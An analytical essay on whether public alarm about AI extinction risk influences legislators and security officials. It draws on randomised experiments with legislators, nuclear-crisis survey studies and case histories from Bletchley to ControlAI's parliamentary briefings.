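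Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports that when researchers emailed legislators about substance use, stories about the sender's own experience or motives increased clicks on a fact sheet. Legislators opened and answered the emails less often when the story was about somebody else. Coxon was writing about his own work and resignation, which could be one reason his warning spread further than general statements about AI risk. This is only a guess, because the trials involved a different subject and a different medium.

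### Briefings and who gives them

To test whether information changes legislators' positions, and not just whether their offices click on a link, researchers have used briefings on real bills and checked which legislators then cosponsored them.

Legislators may know little about what they approve, which leaves room for information to make a difference. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, gives an example from 1971, when the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". The sponsor was playing a prank on his colleagues. Zelizer also explains that researchers can't measure the effect of information just by watching a legislature, because party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know and may share it with people who were going to agree anyway.

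Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning state legislators to receive a legislative staffer's briefings on research about pending veterans' bills. The briefings raised the share of legislators cosponsoring a bill by about 5 percentage points, making a briefed legislator about 60% more likely to support it. Zelizer also found, in a dissertation covering three such studies, that briefings had the most influence on bills that legislators were already ideologically inclined to support. Briefings therefore seem to work more by reducing legislators' uncertainty than by winning over opponents.

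Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, then tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. In 2016 they returned to the same legislature, in the south-eastern United States, for a study of 81 of the 99 members of its lower house and 16 bills about veterans. Some legislators were due to meet the staffer, and others a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. Both men gave the same information in person, covering four randomly chosen bills with each legislator. The staffer met 25 of his 29 legislators, and the veteran met 22 of his 24.

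The staffer's briefings raised support for a bill by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. The raw difference between the staffer's group and the control group was more than 10 points, but the researchers adjusted for the bills he briefed legislators on being, by chance, more popular already. If all 29 legislators were due briefings on four bills each, an increase of 4 points is about five extra cosponsorships in the whole experiment.

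Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators probably trust non-partisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only one staffer with one advocate, and the staffer may have been better at explaining bills. He had also briefed legislators there the year before.

Professional lobbyists did no better in three further experiments, all in a north-eastern state. In two of them, a lobbyist for a private college asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes and also sent some of them a one-page research report. The report made them no more likely to tweet. In the third, the president of an association of colleges emailed some of 196 legislators about student aid and asked them to post a hashtag. None of the 196 posted it, whether or not they had received the email. These results show how easily an office can ignore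 a well-researched email, but they don't show that lobbying is useless, since lobbyists often want something less public than a tweet, such as a change to a clause in a bill.

Most of the people who warn Congress about AI, including Nate Soares and campaign groups such as ControlAI, are advocates. Evidence from veterans' bills suggests that a sympathetic meeting with an advocate might not change what a member supports. AI could be different because legislators know less about it than about veterans' benefits, so they may learn more from a first briefing. They may also find it harder to tell whether an outsider is right.

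A briefing can also influence legislators who did not receive it. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, which features an interview with Zelizer, reports that his briefings changed the behaviour of legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. It also covers Christian Fong's research on Congress, which found that when a member joined a new committee mid-term, that member's usual cosponsors began to vote with them more often on the committee's subjects. A few well-informed members could therefore affect many votes on AI. A simple comparison between briefed and unbriefed legislators may also understate a briefing's effect, because some of the unbriefed legislators heard about it from colleagues.

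### Dinners, donors and constituents

The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and Yoshinaka (2022) in which lobbyists approached legislative staff about an education item in a state budget. Legislators were 12 percentage points more likely to support the item publicly on social media when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner, but a meeting in the capitol building had no reliable effect. A dinner usually lasts longer than an office meeting, and an aide may feel obliged to return the favour. The experiment doesn't show whether these or other differences explain the result.

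It also shows that a private dinner can lead a legislator to post, and the Twitter studies would have counted that post as congressional attention.

Money can help an advocate get a meeting. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite Kalla and Broockman's (2015) randomised field experiment on access to congressional officials as evidence that campaign contributions make senior staff more likely to meet an interest group. The experiment was about access, so it can't show whether donors then changed anyone's mind. For AI policy, it suggests that companies and wealthy campaigners may get a hearing without a viral post, while groups with little money have more to gain from public alarm.

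Constituents may also be more persuasive than professionals in some circumstances. Camp and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Yan, in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. This experiment is the closest to how a viral post might affect a politician, by prompting people who see it to call. The result is in slight tension with the finding that aides regard constituents' letters as unrepresentative, though a legislator can think a caller is unusual and still want that person's vote.

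### What the experiments add to the Twitter studies

Randomisation solves the main problem with the Twitter studies, which is that the same news can move the public and Congress at once. Legislators with and without one of Zelizer's briefings saw the same news, so the briefing is the best explanation for any difference in cosponsorship larger than chance would produce. Cosponsoring a bill is also an action, whereas the Twitter studies measured only attention.

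However, the experiments cover a much smaller part of the process, showing only what happens once someone contacts a legislator. They can't show whether alarm on social media leads to more contacts, or leads offices to accept meetings they would otherwise have refused. Together with the Twitter studies, they make it plausible that online attention leads to briefings and that some briefings change what legislators do, but nobody has tested that whole sequence with random assignment.

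The experiments on briefings and lobbying also concerned proposals already before a legislature. They tested whether information can win a bill more supporters, so they provide little evidence about how a subject gets onto the agenda. Until legislators had written bills on AI risk, the main challenge was getting the subject onto the agenda. None of these experiments involved security officials.

Nearly all the experiments took place in state legislatures, and it isn't clear how well the results apply elsewhere. The south-eastern legislature where the staffer's briefings worked had few staff, low salaries and sessions of about four months, so good briefings may have been rare there. A member of Congress gets many briefings, and one more might add little. But on a technical subject like AI, even a large office may have nobody who can judge whether a briefing is sound.

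### Who supplies the technical knowledge

In 1974, Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to give members non-partisan analysis of scientific subjects, from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it in 1995. On 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon's post, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) called for Congress to rebuild the office. Moran argued that members now have few trustworthy sources on technology, and that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That would be about 357 lobbyists, although many of them presumably work on other issues, such as tax and competition law.

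Moran, writing an opinion piece for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, overstates the gap, since Congress still has other support agencies that staff can consult. But the experiments support part of his argument. If legislators treat information about AI as they treated the briefings on veterans' bills, an adviser who works for Congress could persuade them more than an equally knowledgeable one from a company or a campaign.

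A rebuilt office might still disappoint if it mainly published reports. The staffer in the experiments met with each legislator to explain specific bills that were about to advance. The one-page reports that the college lobbyist emailed had no effect, perhaps because of their source, their format, or both. To affect legislation, the office would probably need staff who could brief members at short notice, including in the week after a viral warning, when members have questions that their own aides may not be able to answer.

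Without such an office, members have to get expertise from elsewhere. The special committee on AI that one senior Democrat wanted would be one source, but it is often easier to ask an outside group or the companies themselves. AI companies know more than anyone about their own systems, but they have the most to lose from a strict law, and an aide with no technical training will struggle to tell an honest objection from a self-interested one. Some outside groups instead place fellows with technical knowledge in legislators' offices. These fellows have the same access as staff, but legislators who know who is paying them may trust them less than the staffer in Zelizer's experiments.

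## How security officials respond to public opinion

None of the experiments on briefings and lobbying involved security officials. The research that comes closest to studying them is mostly about military force. Political scientists have asked politicians and government staff to imagine a crisis, and have randomly varied the description of public opinion in the scenario.

In these experiments, the researchers tell all participants about the crisis and then ask what they would do. The experiments can therefore test whether public opinion changes an official's position or advice, but they can't show whether it makes an official notice a subject, which a viral warning about AI would have to do first.

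### Israeli and British legislators

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) surveyed current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. The respondents were politicians, although some had been ministers. They read a scenario in which ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to attack a town and take hostages. Some attackers had escaped back into Lebanon, and the government was considering sending special forces and planes against their bases.

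The researchers randomly assigned each member to read that a poll showed strong public support for the operation or strong opposition to it. According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, the scenario also said that the media had covered the situation extensively and that citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the poll from that of the protests or the letters. But it is a more realistic test than a poll alone, because legislators also learn of real public alarm through several channels at once.

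Members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they believed that a government would suffer serious political damage if it defied the public. The survey asked them about losing support in the polls, struggling to pass other policies, losing seats and falling from power. A career intelligence analyst faces none of these directly, so the results help explain why politicians respond to the public but give little reason to expect the same of career staff.

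The sample was small. The researchers found contact details for 288 people who had served in the Knesset since 1996, and 87 of them answered. About three-quarters of those had left the Knesset and had no seat to lose, so sitting members might respond more strongly. The researchers also tried to ensure that members answered for themselves, for example by giving each a personal access code. That makes the answers better evidence of what members think, but it leaves out the aides who would normally help them decide.

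Tomz and colleagues also tested whether public opinion can affect security policy more slowly, through elections. They asked citizens in Israel and the United States to evaluate hypothetical parties or candidates whose policies and personal characteristics varied randomly. Security policy mattered about as much to voters as economic and religious policy, and far more than characteristics such as a candidate's gender or experience. Voters can therefore change security policy by changing who is in office, even if no serving official changes their mind. It would be hard to change AI policy this way while voters give AI as low a priority as they did in September 2026.

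Chu and Recchia found that seeing polls influenced British MPs' views on Britain's military presence in the South China Sea, according to a summary in *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025). Public opinion therefore seems to influence legislators even outside emergencies like the one in the Israeli scenario.

British politicians may also respond to public reactions they only imagine. Heaton describes the "Daily Mail test", in which MPs consider how a tabloid might present a policy before they decide on it. He reports on University of East Anglia research suggesting that politicians' assumptions about the media's influence shape British foreign policy more than the coverage itself does. If the same is true of social media, a minister who believes that viral posts change voters' views may act on a post even when it hasn't changed them. The East Anglia research also raises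 the concern that assumptions about media influence could make policy less responsive to actual public opinion.

### Government staff and nuclear weapons

Most studies of public opinion and foreign policy cover only elected politicians and leave out the unelected officials who formulate policies and advise leaders on the use of force, as Lin-Greenberg points out in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2022). Smetana and colleagues included both groups in one experiment. They surveyed 103 British MPs, 406 British government employees and 420 American government employees between October 2024 and January 2025.

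Participants imagined they were the national security adviser to the president or prime minister. In the first scenario, Iran had used nerve agents against American or British bases in the Middle East, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 civilians. The leader had publicly threatened a nuclear response to such an attack and was now choosing between a limited nuclear strike and a large conventional strike. The nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage. The conventional strike would cause less damage but had only a moderate chance of success.

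Some participants read that 81% of citizens would support a nuclear response, and others that 81% would oppose one. Participants then said how likely they were to advise a nuclear strike, and how likely they thought their leader was to prefer one. In another scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian troops, and participants were asked whether India's prime minister would respond with nuclear weapons. Indian public opinion varied in the same way. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely", first when the public opposed a nuclear response and then when it supported one.

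| Group | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Expect their own leader to prefer one | Expect India's leader to prefer a nuclear strike on Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% | 61% → 82% |
| UK government employees | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% | 58% → 83% |
| UK members of Parliament | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% | 64% → 77% |

Public opinion changed the advice of MPs and British government employees by the same amount, 16 percentage points. This is surprising if politicians respond mainly because they face elections. However, there were so few MPs that the comparison is imprecise. If the researchers divided them about equally, roughly 10 of 51 would have advised a nuclear strike when the public was opposed, compared with 18 of 52 when it was in favour. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on MPs runs from about zero to 33 points, so they could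 be much more or much less responsive than government employees.

The researchers gave a third of the government employees no information about public opinion. These employees' answers generally fell between those of the other two groups, which suggests that the public can both encourage officials to use nuclear weapons and restrain them. Similarly, public alarm about extinction might lead officials to support limits on AI companies, while alarm about China might lead them to oppose those limits.

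Smetana and colleagues call all their participants elites, but the government employees were not necessarily security officials. They worked in policy roles, possibly in areas such as housing or schools, and joined the study through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting survey participants. The researchers chose them because serving senior advisers are difficult to survey and government employees at least know how policy is made. But a civil servant asked to imagine being the national security adviser may rely on a poll more than someone who has spent a career studying Iran.

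The poll may also have been more persuasive because it came in a classified memo from the director of national intelligence, alongside casualty estimates and military options. This implied that advisers could properly consider public opinion, an endorsement that a viral post lacks. The memo also said that members of the government disagreed about whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Israeli scenario similarly described a divided security establishment. Officials may rely more on public opinion when experts disagree, though neither experiment tested what happens when experts agree. Experts do disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so the public might have some influence there.

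### When the public matters less

In the remaining scenario, North Korea had fired nuclear missiles at a South Korean port and at an American or British aircraft carrier group. Public opinion seemed to matter less here. When the public supported a nuclear response, the share of participants who would advise one was 9 to 11 points higher, but the increase was statistically significant only for British government employees. This does not show that American employees and MPs ignored the public, since the increases were similar in all three groups. Smetana and colleagues suggest that strategic considerations outweigh domestic politics once another country has used nuclear weapons. They also note that retaliation is closer to most nuclear powers' doctrine than using nuclear weapons first.

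Public opinion also seems to affect officials' views on real policies. *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, by Peez and Bethke, reports an experiment with 253 American foreign-policy practitioners about sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to Smetana and colleagues, information about public opinion affected the practitioners' preferences. These practitioners are probably more similar to security officials than a general sample of government employees is. However, sanctions were already a prominent subject that people working on foreign policy would have been thinking about, whereas many security staff have no such reason to be thinking about loss of control of AI.

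Specialists may be harder to influence when their profession has strong views of its own. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* compared members of the public with US State Department employees in the same experiment. The employees were more opposed to military action against other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace overall. Hanson and Knuppe's *Polarization versus professionalism* compared the public with mid-career American military officers and found that the officers were far more opposed to using the military inside the United States.

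Both comparisons show that the specialists and the public start from different positions, but neither tested whether learning what the public wanted would change the specialists' minds. Military officers have professional rules about domestic deployment and may be reluctant to abandon them because of a poll. The equivalent for AI risk is less clear, since few security staff were trained to have a view on whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

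The public's opinion may also come from the elites it is supposed to influence. Saunders (2015) argues in *War and the Inner Circle* that the public knows little about foreign policy and tends to take its cues from elites, which gives elites a crucial role in democratic decisions about force. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers invent the public's opinion. The problem did arise in September 2026, because prominent politicians helped to spread Coxon's post. A security official who became more concerned that week might have been responding to senators, or to Coxon's standing as a former Anthropic researcher, rather than to the public.

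There is some evidence that public opinion has affected real security decisions. Smetana and colleagues cite historical research by Nina Tannenwald, which found that American decision-makers were acutely aware of public opposition to nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She considers this opposition one of the main reasons the United States did not use nuclear weapons in its conflicts with North Korea, China and North Vietnam. But the opposition followed two bombings and lasted for decades, so it is better evidence that a lasting public conviction can influence security decisions than that a few weeks of alarm online can.

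### Social media as intelligence

Security staff can also use social media without caring what the public thinks. A cyber analyst might search X for stolen passwords, a group claiming responsibility for an attack, or a researcher's description of a flaw in an AI model. The analyst wants to know whether a post is true and adds anything new, so a post with 40 views could be more useful than one with 170 million. A minister's political adviser, however, may read a post mainly because many people have seen it.

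Evidence that an agency monitors social media is not evidence that it responds to public opinion. Coxon's post could have interested security officials either as a former employee's claim about what people building AI believe or as a sign that many people were worried. If officials responded by asking AI companies for test results, they were probably treating the post as information about a threat, whereas a speech to reassure people would probably have been a response to public opinion. Officials may also get information about threats privately, as they apparently did when Amazon warned the government about Anthropic's models in June 2026.

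Security officials can use public opinion in another country as intelligence about what its leaders will do. In the India scenario, a poll showing that the Indian public supported a nuclear strike made American and British participants much more likely to expect one. A security analyst might similarly read Chinese social media to judge whether Beijing will restrict its AI companies, while ignoring what Americans post about the same subject.

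Smetana and colleagues think officials may see foreign leaders as more easily swayed by the public than their own leaders. They had expected this because people often see their own side as more principled. But the evidence is mixed. Public opinion had a much larger effect on participants' predictions about India than on their predictions about their own leader's response to North Korea. In the Iran scenario, however, it changed American employees' predictions about their own president by 19 points, nearly as much as the 21 points for India. The three scenarios also differed in many ways besides the country making the decision.

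How officials expect their own leader to respond to the public also matters. An adviser who opposes a nuclear strike, but thinks the public will persuade the president to order one, might start looking for allies or preparing other options. Smetana and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not test it. Public alarm about AI could be most likely to affect career security staff in this way. Staff who consider a viral warning mistaken could still prepare for questions about it from a president or a congressional committee.

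### From military force to AI risk

The difference between the Iran and North Korea scenarios suggests security officials might respond to the public more on some AI risks than on others. If public opinion matters less where doctrine already exists, it should matter least for risks that resemble familiar threats. Security bodies already have staff and procedures for cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China. A cyber agency already works to counter hackers, so it doesn't need public pressure to see why a warning that AI will help them matters.

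Loss of control is different because there may be no foreign government or criminal group behind it. By 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had listed "Threat to Humanity" as one way of presenting AI, but listing a threat doesn't make anyone responsible for dealing with it. Public alarm could have more influence here because there is less doctrine to compete with it, or less because offices can easily ignore a warning that none of them is responsible for. Schiff did not detect any public influence on how Congress discussed competition with other countries, but that result doesn't help decide between these possibilities because it concerned politicians and a more familiar threat.

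The experiments also gave officials a much clearer message than they would get about AI. Participants read that about four in five citizens wanted a particular military response, or that about four in five opposed it. Polling in September 2026 showed that many voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival but considered other issues more important. An official could reasonably conclude from this that the public was worried, but would not learn what it wanted the government to do. View or share counts would be even less informative.

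No study appears to have measured how career security staff respond to online discussion of AI risk. Researchers could adapt the nuclear experiment to do this, perhaps by recruiting former officials, who are usually easier to reach than serving ones. Each participant would read a warning from an AI researcher, and the experimenters would randomly vary how many people had shared it and whether government technical staff found it credible. If only the technical assessment changed participants' advice, that would suggest they treat such posts as intelligence. If the number of shares also changed their advice, public attention would have an effect of its own. The experiment would not show whether officials would have noticed the warning on their own, because every participant would have to read it.

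## 2023 to August 2026: how AI risk reached politicians

Real politicians have to notice the risks of AI before they can respond to them, unlike the participants in the experiments on military force. A few cases from 2023 onwards show how some politicians came to notice these risks. These cases have no control groups, so the best test is to work out what was public, what was private and which came first.

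### Britain and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most powerful experiments for six months. In November, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Other things happened between the letter and the summit, so the sequence alone doesn't establish that public alarm led to the summit.

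| Date in 2023 | Event | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The pause letter appears | Public |
| 29 March | The government publishes a white paper on AI regulation | Public, after months of private drafting |
| 24 April | The government announces a £100 million AI taskforce | Public |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | Private, with a joint statement afterwards |
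| 30 May | Scientists and company heads publish a one-sentence statement on extinction | Public |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit | Public, after private planning |
| 1–2 November | The Bletchley summit takes place | Mostly closed, with a public declaration |

The pause letter had little visible effect on the British government at first. The white paper, published a week later, emphasised innovation and proposed no new regulator or legislation. Officials must have written most of it before the letter appeared, so it is better evidence of where policy stood in March than of how ministers reacted to the letter.

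In late May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The Guardian reported that Downing Street had acknowledged such a risk for the first time.

Six days later, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sunak replied within about a day, saying that people would be concerned by such reports and that the government was looking at the matter carefully. He added that he had pressed AI companies on safety the week before and had already raised the subject with the G7, a group of large democracies. Prime ministers have an obvious reason to claim they were ahead of the news, but the joint statement of 24 May supports his account.

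The extinction statement therefore did not start Sunak's interest. It may have affected the summit, which the government announced eight days later. Officials had probably started earlier, because eight days is very little time to plan an international meeting and win American support. The publicity may still have made it easier to devote the whole summit to safety.

The statement was also not independent of the private meeting. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who warned Sunak at that meeting, all signed the public statement. They may well have known about it when they met him, because organisers need time to collect hundreds of signatures.

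There is little sign that ordinary voters were pushing Sunak. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit. In a survey for Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), an estimated 9% of British adults named AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. The survey came out almost a year after Bletchley, but mass alarm in 2023 would probably have produced a higher figure for AI. Sunak's reply suggests that he expected people to be worried, which could have influenced him whether or not they were.

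Specialist advisers also leave fewer dated records than campaigners do. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote a briefing paper to inform the government's approach, in which they said the country was not resilient enough to AI risks and urged decisive action. It appeared in August, too late to affect the decision to hold a summit, though it could still have affected what the summit discussed. If specialists made the same case privately in April or May, the public record would probably not show it.

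At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible "catastrophic" harm, and Britain set up an institute to test advanced models. Two days before the summit, when there was little time to change the programme, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups had complained in an open letter that it favoured large technology companies and neglected harms that AI was already causing. The dates and Sunak's account suggest that company heads and advisers had more influence on the summit than the public. The public letters seem to have helped mainly by making it respectable for a prime minister to talk about extinction.

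### The White House and the Senate

On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had warned that everyone on Earth would die. Some people in the room laughed. Five weeks later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. President Biden stopped by and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

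The Biden administration was already working on AI before the pause letter. In October 2022 it published a set of principles that dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. In 2023 it gave AI more attention and put more emphasis on catastrophic misuse. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments in July. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

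Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which Reed said gave him more to worry about. Reed was publicising an order for the White House, so his account is not a full explanation. But he credited demonstrations and a film, and if Biden had been responding to public concern, Reed had little reason to play that down.

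Specialists probably had the most influence on the order's details. Its reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a measure few people outside the field would have thought to ask for. Politico later reported that RAND, a research institute, had helped draft those requirements. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so this private influence on policy lasted about fifteen months.

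In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held three closed briefings for all senators and nine AI Insight Forums, where senators questioned invited experts and executives. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* attributes these meetings to how little senators knew about AI. It also claims that few lawmakers had heard of deepfakes before a fake Biden phone call reached New Hampshire voters in 2024. This is probably exaggerated, since the House Intelligence Committee had held a hearing on deepfakes in 2019.

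Schumer announced his plans for AI legislation three weeks after the pause letter, but his office said he had already been circulating a draft framework among experts. The letter may have affected the timing of the announcement without being the reason for it.

The forums were mostly private. The first, in September 2023, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman, along with union and civil-rights leaders, and some senators objected that the press and public could not attend. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Its participants included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers fears of extinction badly overblown. Some senators had therefore heard both sides of the argument almost three years before Coxon's post.

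Congress had spent months on AI risk by May 2024, but this did not lead to a law. That month, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees. Framing AI as a source of innovation had the clearest effect on what the senators asked for.

### Fellows paid for by philanthropists

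Some of the aides who worked on AI during this period were not on the congressional payroll. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains people with technical or policy knowledge and pays for them to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the fellowships. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has long treated the risk of AI catastrophe as a priority.

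Critics argued that a billionaire should not be able to pay for the staff who advise Congress on a subject he cares about. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. Some critics therefore suspected that the fellows would favour licences for advanced AI, which established companies could obtain more easily than new ones. Others worried that staff funded this way would focus on human extinction and neglect discrimination, fraud and other existing harms.

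The programme's defenders replied that congressional offices choose their fellows, supervise them and can ignore their advice. Horizon said it did not direct fellows' policy work. Outside funding for fellows also had a long history, since the American Association for the Advancement of Science had been placing scientists in Congress since 1973. Without fellows, an office with no technical staff might rely more on company lobbyists. Funders other than philanthropists also had a stake in AI policy. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported another group of AI fellows in Congress.

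The critics are right that a funder can influence an office without giving instructions, by choosing whom to train. But an office that asks for an AI fellow has usually already decided that AI matters, so fellows' presence in active offices doesn't prove that they caused the activity. The public record shows who paid the fellows, but little about what they advised or whether members listened. Any effect they had would be easy to mistake for the effect of public alarm, because they were already working in these offices when the 2023 letters appeared.

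### Experts and politicians in Sweden

In Britain and the United States, experts and company heads seem to have raised the possibility of extinction before most politicians did. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Swedish newspaper opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023. A search found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and the researchers judged that 74 were really about it.

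Academics wrote 31 of these pieces, company employees 15 and politicians 14. Three readers classified each piece as mainly about long-term risk (including extinction), mainly about short-term risk (such as biased facial recognition), or having no central argument about risk. Eleven pieces were mainly about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of them, people in industry wrote the other three, sometimes with academics, and politicians wrote none.

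Politicians usually wrote about AI without making risk their main argument. The exact proportion is uncertain because the study's table gives a total of 14 pieces by politicians but classifies only 12, three of them as about short-term risk. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding on long-term risk.

Even among academics, few were raising the alarm. One mathematician wrote all four of the pieces by mathematicians about long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. Most of the growth after ChatGPT's release was in pieces about short-term risk.

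Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate. This is a change for Sweden, where an earlier study found that voters followed the parties' views on computers and robotics. But the new study counted who wrote opinion pieces and did not test whether politicians later adopted the academics' ideas. Editors also choose which pieces to print, and may prefer a professor on a technical subject. Swedish politicians also had a reason to stay quiet, because the European Union was already writing the main law.

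### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, set out to tell politicians directly about the risk of extinction. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes the campaign as starting in Britain with "cold outreach to all lawmakers", but doesn't give the number approached. If "all" is literal, the total is roughly 1,700, the combined membership of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

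Far fewer accepted a meeting. Leticia García Martínez, who ran many of the briefings, held 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026 (García Martínez, 2026, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). She and her colleagues met parliamentarians in 126 of these meetings and only staff in the other 14. About 42% of the meetings were with members of the Commons, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with members of the devolved legislatures.

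ControlAI asks politicians to support a short statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, and that 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, a conflict of interest that it declares.

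We can't infer from this conversion rate how a briefing would affect a typical parliamentarian. Those who agree to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI are probably more curious or worried than those who ignore the email. Some might have signed without a briefing if ControlAI had just sent them the statement. Zelizer avoided this problem in experiments with American state legislators by choosing at random whom to brief. ControlAI has no randomly chosen group of unbriefed politicians for comparison, so although many politicians signed after a briefing, we can't tell how many signed because of it.

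Some supporters certainly signed without a meeting. Even if the 48.5% rate applied to all of the 160 or so meetings held by May 2026, those meetings would account for fewer than 80 of the 125 signatures. The other signatures must have come mostly from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez's plausible explanation is that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and growth was steady until there were 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, and members found it easier to sign when people they trusted had done so.

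The rate also rose over time. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported a rate of one in three. A year later the overall rate was nearly one in two, which implies that about 60% of the lawmakers ControlAI met in the second year signed, unless some of its earlier contacts signed late. Practice and introductions from colleagues may have helped. Deepfakes and visible progress in AI may have helped too, since García Martínez notes that they were making politicians more receptive.

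The politicians signed a statement that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. Signatories did not themselves have to say that AI could cause extinction, and a Labour MP could sign as a reminder of party policy. The signatures are good evidence of support for regulation, but much weaker evidence of support for the ban that ControlAI wants.

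The reference to experts is deliberate, because García Martínez found that politicians asked for proof when she simply said AI could cause extinction. They were more willing to listen when she showed them the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories. So the statement was still influencing politicians two or three years later, when she brought a copy to their offices. A count of posts or news articles in the weeks after its publication would miss this influence.

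Most of the public activity came after the private meetings. ControlAI's tool for emailing politicians became popular mainly in the second half of 2025, months after the briefings began. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to five to ten signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the problem more prominent for MPs, some of whom then agreed to meet. Some of the people who wrote probably came through social media, since ControlAI also worked with video makers who have more than 20 million subscribers between them.

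Some supporters went on to act in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates that covered superintelligence, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Bills from individual members very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

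According to lgonza, ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. The comparison with eight other campaigns is useful, but it slightly overstates ControlAI's speed and reach. It measures from December 2024, although García Martínez dates her first briefings to September. It also puts the campaign's reach at 8.9% of parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. That is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses, but 32 of the 125 supporters are from elsewhere. Counting only the 93 at Westminster gives between 6% and 7%.

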